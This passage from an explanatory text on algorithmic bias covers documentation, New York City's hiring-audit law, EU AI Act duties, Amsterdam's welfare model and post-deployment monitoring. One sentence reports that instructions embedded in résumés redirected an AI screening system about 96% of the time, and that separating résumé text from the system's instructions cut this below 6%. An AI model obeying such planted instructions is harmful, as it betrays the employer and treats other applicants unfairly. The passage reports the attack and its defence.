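| Sample | 3,000 applicants from A (1,200 judged qualified) and 2,000 from B (560 judged qualified) |
| True positive rates | 60% in both groups. Difference of 0 points, 95% interval −4.9 to 4.9 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 for B compared with A, 95% interval 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Combined groups | 14% of B's women shortlisted, 0.47 times the rate for A's women, 95% interval 0.39 to 0.55 |
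| Alternative tried | A screen with the same accuracy and a ratio of 0.80. Rejected because its true positive rates were 57% for A and 66% for B |
| Remaining gap | 9 points in selection rates between A and B. Low rate for B's women unexplained |
| Conditions of use | No use until a second panel has reassessed 200 of B's applicants marked unqualified. New test needed for any other job or threshold |

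The counts in the table let an outsider recalculate the ratio of 0.70. If the developer had written only "We tested the screen and found no bias against qualified applicants," the statement would have been true by one measure, but nobody could have checked it. The interval also shows that the true positive rates, though equal in the test, could differ by nearly five points in either direction.

The reassessment condition addresses the screen's main weakness, which is that its equal true positive rates depend on the assessors' judgments of who is qualified. If the assessors overlooked 240 capable people in B, as in the earlier example, those people would make up a sixth of the 1,440 applicants marked unqualified. A sample of 200 of these applicants should include about 33 capable people, enough to reveal the assessors' mistake.

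The restriction on thresholds matters to a buyer, because the same scores would give a much lower ratio at a stricter threshold.

### What developers report in practice

Few developers disclose this much. In a 2024 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently but often left out the sections on evaluation and limitations, where a reader would look for disparities. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads rose somewhat afterwards. That suggests users value the information, though it doesn't show that they chose fairer models.

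The large laboratories write much longer documents, but bias can be a small part of them. The bias section of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 consists of political even-handedness, election integrity and BBQ, the multiple-choice benchmark described earlier. Anthropic reports that the model performed similarly to previous models on bias and integrity. In the later card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes its standard safety results as mixed compared with the previous version, but this summary covers harmful requests and user wellbeing as well as bias.

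None of the three topics in the Sonnet 5 section involves choosing between job applicants, so an employer can't learn from them whether the model would favour one group's résumés. Independent researchers have done more to answer that question, using paired tests like those of Gao and colleagues.

A laboratory can't test every use of its model, but hiring is a predictable use, and the laboratory could run a standard paired test on several thousand applications before each release. Employers would still have to test their own systems, because results change with the instructions they give the model, but they could avoid starting with a model that had a large known gap.

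### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bans employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

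The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race and by the two combined. If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Using the median can hide a disparity, because few employers shortlist half their applicants. For the hiring screen, the ratio would be about 0.80 at the median but 0.70 at the threshold the company uses.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a severe disparity as long as it publishes the result, although other discrimination laws still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

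Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies if they rely on a tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight can therefore conclude that it needs no audit, while a competitor that gives the same software's score more weight than anything else has to publish one.

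For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs are exempt. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a missing document is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

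Nearly all the published results looked good, and only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected (2.3%) were below 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later analysed 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If audits had 30 ratios each, and every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half the audits would contain at least one. The low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found all involved race, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

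Both studies could examine only what employers had chosen to publish. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some people in the auditing business also said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below the four-fifths threshold. If they are right, the published audits make the tools on the market look fairer than they are.

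Missing data makes the published ratios less reliable still. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

selected / (known + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (known + unknown)

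Suppose another 500 people had applied through the hiring screen without stating their group. If all of them belonged to B, its selection rate could be anywhere from 16.8% (420/2,500) to 36.8% (920/2,500), depending on how many were selected. Compared with A's 30%, that gives a ratio between 0.56 and 1.23, so the audit could not establish which group did better. Across the published audits, 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. Under the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure falls to 28%, which is still far higher than the share reported.

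Some audits had little connection to the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Combined ratios can also hide disparities in individual jobs, as they did for the pymetrics models. Auditors may also use invented test data when there are too few real records. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the resulting ratios didn't measure how the hiring tool scored people.

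The city did little to catch such problems. New York's State Comptroller reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency depended on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the staff's calls to the city's hotline about automated hiring tools never reached it.

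The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It also has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, and its early priorities include algorithmic decisions. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency asks about them.

Better enforcement won't solve null compliance as long as employers can decide privately that a tool is exempt. The city could require them to file a short explanation whenever they make that decision. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that laws like this one create a central public archive that uses a standard format and bans overwriting old reports. They found employers replacing one year's audit with the next at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a disparity has grown.

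### Ritual and legal risk

One objection to documentation is that companies learn to produce the paperwork without changing their systems. Black and colleagues' interviews with US lenders support this. If a lender wants to use a model that has a disparate impact, its staff often prepare a memo for regulators that describes the model, its inputs and performance, the tests, any viable alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. Some firms were comfortable justifying a disparity by projected losses or common industry practice without looking for another model. One engineer said many institutions wanted only "a credible performance" of a search.

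The memo still has some value, because a lender that found an alternative has to give a reason for rejecting it, and a regulator who can demand the underlying tests can challenge that reason. A firm also has to do some searching to have anything to record. Documentation seems to work best when its reader has power over the company. New York's law relies heavily on job seekers, who can do little in response to an audit beyond applying elsewhere. Bank regulators have more power, but their examinations are confidential, so outsiders cannot use them to check the lenders' claims.

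Written findings can also be used against the company that wrote them. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives a rejected applicant much of the evidence needed to begin a disparate impact case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for ignoring New York's law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination suit could cost far more, so a lawyer might advise a client to risk the fine. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing when the law doesn't require it could itself increase a firm's legal risk.

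DLA Piper suggests having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyer and client out of court. This lets a company look for problems candidly, but it doesn't help buyers or applicants. A company that later wants to defend itself with the results will generally have to disclose them. Avoiding tests is poor protection, because a complainant can calculate selection rates from the employer's own decisions.

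Legislators could protect companies that publish honest audits. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered such a safe harbour. A narrow version might bar complainants from using a published audit as evidence for six months while the employer fixed the problem. But people rejected during those months would lose evidence they might need.

The change in federal policy has also created the opposite risk. If a developer writes that it chose a screen "to raise B's share of the shortlist", a rejected applicant from A could cite the note as evidence of disparate treatment. The entry for the hiring screen is safer because it gives the screen's mistakes about qualified people as the reason for the choice. That must be the real reason, though, and a dated note written before the test is much better evidence of this than a memo written after a complaint.

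### The EU AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act will require documentation for high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The duties for these uses were due to begin in August 2026, but legislators postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices, have until August 2, 2028. Three of the duties bear directly on disparities:

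- **Data governance (Article 10).** Developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to reduce them, and identify gaps. They must also state what they assume the data measures, which would have required the maker of the hospital algorithm to defend its use of cost.
- **Technical documentation (Article 11).** Before release, developers must describe their design choices, data and tests, including how they measured potentially discriminatory effects and how accurate the system is for particular groups. Test reports need a date and a signature.
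- **Rights assessment (Article 27).** Certain deployers must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what will happen if the risks materialise. They must do this before first use and notify the regulator of the results.

The rights assessment requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to write an assessment, even though the Act lists hiring as a high-risk use.

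The Act puts most of the work on developers, who have the training data and can run the tests. New York's law puts it on employers, whose auditors may have neither the data nor the means to test the system. The Act's technical documentation goes to regulators on request, not to the public. Companies therefore risk less by recording a disparity frankly, but rejected applicants can't check the record. The Act also sets no maximum disparity and doesn't specify which measure to use, so a developer could meet the documentation requirements with a measure that makes its system look fairer than it is.

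Systems on the market before December 2, 2027 are exempt from these requirements unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers without the documentation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if unmodified. Orrick adds that companies with fewer than 750 employees can use simplified forms if their turnover or balance sheet is below a set limit. Company size is a poor guide to potential harm, since a small supplier's model may screen millions of applicants. Employers can make the full record a condition of purchase when they buy from such a supplier or buy a tool that predates the deadline.

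## Monitoring for disparities after deployment

A bias test covers one version of a system, one set of applicants and one decision threshold. All of these can change once the system is in use, so a system that passed its tests can still develop a disparity.

New applicants may differ from those in the test. Suppose a hospital tests a hiring model on locally trained nurses and then starts recruiting abroad. If the model doesn't recognise foreign qualifications, its selection rate for some ethnic groups will fall, even though the software hasn't changed. Applicants can also learn to influence a system. In tests by Roy and colleagues, instructions embedded in résumés worked about 96% of the time. Separating résumé text from the system's own instructions cut that figure to below 6%. If younger applicants embed instructions more often than older ones, the system will favour them in a way that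 tests on ordinary résumés would miss.

A supplier's update can have the same effect as a stricter threshold. In the earlier example with scores averaging 60 in group A and 55.8 in group B, the company selected 30% of A and 21% of B. If a new version scores everyone five points lower and the company keeps its threshold, the rates fall to about 20% and 13%. The adverse impact ratio drops from 0.70 to 0.65, even though the new version ranks applicants in the same order.

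People may also follow a system's advice unevenly. For example, loan officers may overturn its refusals more often for one group than for another. The lender can't find the resulting gap in approval rates by checking the model alone.

### Feedback loops

A system's decisions can determine what data its developer collects next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can turn a small difference into a large one. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers, and the crimes those officers find become new records.

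Their model has one officer, two areas and an urn that contains a ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day goes as follows:

1. Draw a ball at random, put it back and send the officer to the matching area.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, add another ball of that colour.

Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B. If patrols were proportional to crime, the officer would visit A on 47.6% of days. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, A supplies 47.6% of the first new balls, so its share of the urn begins to fall and the officer visits it less. By the time A's share is 40%, it supplies only 37.7% of new balls. B's share of new balls is always larger than its share of the urn, so in the long run the officer goes only to B.

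The problem occurs even when the areas have equal crime rates, because the long-run split is then random and the officer never learns that the rates are equal. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

The researchers also simulated patrols in two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use based on public health data. The correct share of patrols for the busier area was 56.7%, but the model eventually sent all of them there. If such areas differ in racial make-up, one group's drug use will lead to far more arrests than another's.

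Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the police go. By the researchers' formula, giving reports and police discoveries equal weight would send about 60% of patrols to the busier Oakland area, which is only slightly too many. But that estimate assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, the loop persisted even with many reported crimes.

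The proposed correction discards some of the crimes that police find. If officers spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B, and the areas have equal crime rates, they will find nine crimes in A for every one in B. Discarding 90% of those from A and 10% of those from B leaves equal numbers. This brought the simulated patrols close to the correct shares. The correction can't account for officers who notice or record crime more readily in one area, because it assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

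### Amsterdam's welfare model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious. If it does, investigators can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of their investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's decision. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found errors, and less bias. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the purpose was less to catch fraudsters than to spare people debt from being overpaid.

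Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents a joint investigation by Trouw, MIT Technology Review and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Amsterdam trained its model on 3,400 past welfare investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model on several measures:

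| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The gap is 70% by the false positive rate, which counts only people who didn't need investigating. The city's measure makes the gap look smaller because it divides by everyone in the group, including people the model correctly flagged. But it is more practical because it requires investigation results only for flagged applicants.

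The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers' mistakes, by contrast, more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

The city reweighted its training data by Western and non-Western nationality to correct the model. This removed most of the gap between those groups, and internal tests suggested that the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city hadn't checked results for parents, and the disparity for them grew.

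The city also consulted its Participation Council, which included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's criticism led developers to drop inputs such as age, but in March 2022 the council called for the project to end. It thought scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. It found that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and that Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

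The threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so the training data overrepresented suspicious cases. That could explain why the model flagged too many applicants, but not why the bias changed direction.

The city gives a more favourable account on its research site, Openresearch.amsterdam. It reports fewer false positives than under the old method and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's effectiveness are hard to reconcile, but the city may be right that the bias analysis is inconclusive. If half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men, the rate for women would be 22% higher. But the z statistic would be only 1.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

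The alderman responsible stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't be sure that the model didn't discriminate. Staff had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

Stopping was reasonable because the model had no clear benefit to justify the risk. But the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. It should monitor their decisions as closely as it monitored the model's. It should also correct the *Researchworthiness* entry in its Algorithm Register, which lists the system as out of use but still includes the claim, made before the pilot, that the system treats most groups more equally than caseworkers do.

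### How many people a check needs

Suppose an employer's model selected 30% of every group before release, and the employer wants to know if the rate for group B has fallen to 21%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the number of people it needs from B is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pB(1 − pB) + pA(1 − pA)/k] / (pA − pB)²

Here pA and pB are the selection rates, and k is the number of A applicants for each B applicant. The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection. With groups of equal size, n is 364. If B makes up 5% of 1,000 monthly applicants, k is 19 and n is 171. B has 50 applicants a month, so the employer must wait three to four months. Detecting a fall from 30% to 27% would take three years.

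The employer can get an answer sooner by comparing the groups' average scores. If scores follow a bell curve, rates of 30% and 21% correspond to a gap of 0.28 standard deviations between the averages, which the employer could detect with about 105 applicants from B, or two months' worth. Before installing an update, it can also run the past year's applications through the new version, which gives it scores for 600 applicants from B at once.

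Checking too often causes false alarms. If both groups really have a 30% selection rate and B has 50 applicants a month, the ratio will fall below 0.8 about one month in seven. An employer that acts on the ratio alone has more than an 80% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Monthly significance tests reduce this chance to 46%. Testing a running total each month still carries a false-alarm risk of about 19% over ten tests.

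Testing every four months lowers the annual risk of a false alarm to 14%. The employer could reduce it to 5% by raising the cutoff for z from 1.96 to 2.39, but each test's chance of detecting a real fall to 21% would then drop from about 86% to 74%. It is better to keep the lower cutoff for starting an inquiry, which takes few resources, and require stronger evidence before withdrawing the system.

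### A monitoring plan

For each application, the employer should log the date, model version, instructions, threshold, score, recommendation and final decision, including any reason for overruling the system. It should keep applicants' group membership in a separate file that only the testing team can open. A plan for this employer could look like this:

| Check | When | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
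| Number of applicants and missing answers, by group | Monthly | A group's applications rise or fall by half | An analyst looks for a cause, such as a broken form |
| Past applications and paired tests, run on the new version | Before any change to the model, instructions or threshold | A larger gap than the employer accepted at release | The employer keeps the old version while the developer investigates |
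| Selection rates before and after human review | Every four months | Ratio below 0.8 and z of at least 1.96 | A named manager investigates within two weeks, and suspends automatic rejections if the next test confirms the gap |
| Random sample of rejected applications | Every six months | True positive rates more than 10 points apart | The developer re-examines the label and inputs |
| Complaints and appeals | As they arrive | One credible report that the system shuts out a kind of applicant | A recruiter reviews similar rejections immediately |

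The manager needs the authority to stop the system without approval from the department that benefits from it. A very large gap should also lead to immediate action. If B's selection rate fell to 5%, only two or three of its 50 monthly applicants would succeed, compared with the usual 15, and waiting for the scheduled test would be hard to justify.

### People the system rejected

Outcome records cover only the people a system accepted. If a model wrongly rejects everyone in a group who has a short credit history, no new outcome records will reveal the mistake.

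The employer can estimate how many qualified applicants the screen rejects by having assessors who don't know the scores review a random sample of rejected applications. In the original hiring example, the screen shortlisted 336 qualified people from B and rejected 1,580 people from B, of whom 224 were qualified. A random sample of 200 of these rejections would contain about 28 qualified people. This scales up to about 221 qualified people rejected, which gives an estimated true positive rate of 60%, with a 95% range of roughly 53% to 69%.

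Assessors can't tell whether a borrower will repay, so a lender may need to approve a few randomly chosen applicants just below its threshold and see whether they do. The lender loses money if these loans default, and the borrower can be left in debt, so the lender should keep them small. Welfare agencies that investigate randomly chosen claimants burden people who have given no cause for suspicion, so a brief check of paperwork is easier to justify than a home visit.

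### Complaints, appeals and outside audits

If an online form fails with a particular screen reader and the people affected give up before applying, a complaint can reveal the problem but statistics can't. The employer should therefore offer a way to complain that doesn't depend on completing the application, and should log technical failures even when nobody complains.

Appeals provide evidence about individual mistakes. If reviewers overturn 40% of the rejections appealed by people in group B but only 15% of those appealed by people in group A, the system may be making more errors about group B. The comparison is only suggestive, because people who appeal aren't a random sample, and those with the least time or confidence may never appeal.

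Outside auditors can test for disparities that an organisation has avoided examining. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. A 2023 investigation found bias against women, parents and people who weren't native Dutch speakers. The city has suspended the system.

Without monitoring, disparities can last for years. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency used a simple set of rules to choose students for checks, and these rules contributed to indirect discrimination. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines the rules and tests software that searches for groups of similar cases with unusual results, without using demographic data. The software can suggest where to look, but someone still has to find out whether the cases share a protected attribute.

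Privacy law doesn't have to prevent an outside audit. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes one in Amsterdam in which journalists wrote the tests and city staff ran them on applicants' data, returning only totals. The journalists had to place some trust in the city because they couldn't check the individual records.

### Meta's housing ads

Few companies publish regular monitoring results, but a US court settlement required Meta to undergo regular monitoring. In 2022 the government alleged that Meta's algorithms used protected attributes to determine who saw housing ads. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build the system mentioned earlier for reducing disparities in who sees the ads. The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would run until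 June 27, 2026.

The monitoring compares the people eligible to see each ad with those who actually saw it. The difference, called variance, is roughly the share of views that would have to go to another group for the two audiences to match. If women were 50% of the eligible audience but received 42% of views, the variance would be 8%. Meta had to keep variance low for an agreed share of ads. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the consultancy that checked Meta's figures, gives these results for ads with at least 300 views in the last four months of 2023:

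| Groups compared | Variance no higher than | Required share of ads | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% |

Meta met every target, but nearly one ad in five still had a racial variance above 10%. The results for race also depend on BISG estimates, and Guidehouse found that these results were sensitive to the confidence level Meta required before using an estimate.

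The review also found a fault in Meta's monitoring. Meta measured each eligible audience from a sample of users, and its software was supposed to raise an alert if more than 1% of samples in a day fell below three-quarters of the requested size. Over five weeks, about 10% of samples fell below that threshold. Meta discovered the problem only while following up Guidehouse's tests on invented data. Guidehouse calculated that the fault was too small to change whether Meta met its targets, but a company without an outside reviewer might not have noticed it.

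### Who has to monitor

A deployer knows who applies, which threshold it uses and when its staff overrule the system, while the developer knows what has changed in the model and can combine results from many customers. If 40 employers each receive 50 applications a month from group B, the developer sees 2,000 a month, enough to detect a problem they share within days. The developer still has to look at each employer and job separately, as the pymetrics results showed.

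Contracts should require the developer to announce updates in advance and keep the old version available for comparison. The deployer should share selection rates and complaints, and report changes to its threshold or instructions.

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will divide the work in a similar way for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, under a post-market monitoring plan. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. Deployers who have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the developer and the authorities and stop using it.

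Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. For the employer with 50 applicants a month from B, six months of logs would be enough to detect a fall in selection rate from 30% to 21%, but not to 27%. The employer should keep monthly totals for longer, which it can do without keeping applicants' names.

Under Article 73, developers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could qualify. The start of the 15 days is less clear when a disparity emerges gradually from statistics, and a written trigger for reporting would help settle the date. Reports usually go to national authorities, but Orrick explains that the EU's AI Office will receive them for some systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

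Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants can count as the developer of a high-risk system. It must then write the monitoring plan itself instead of leaving that to its supplier.
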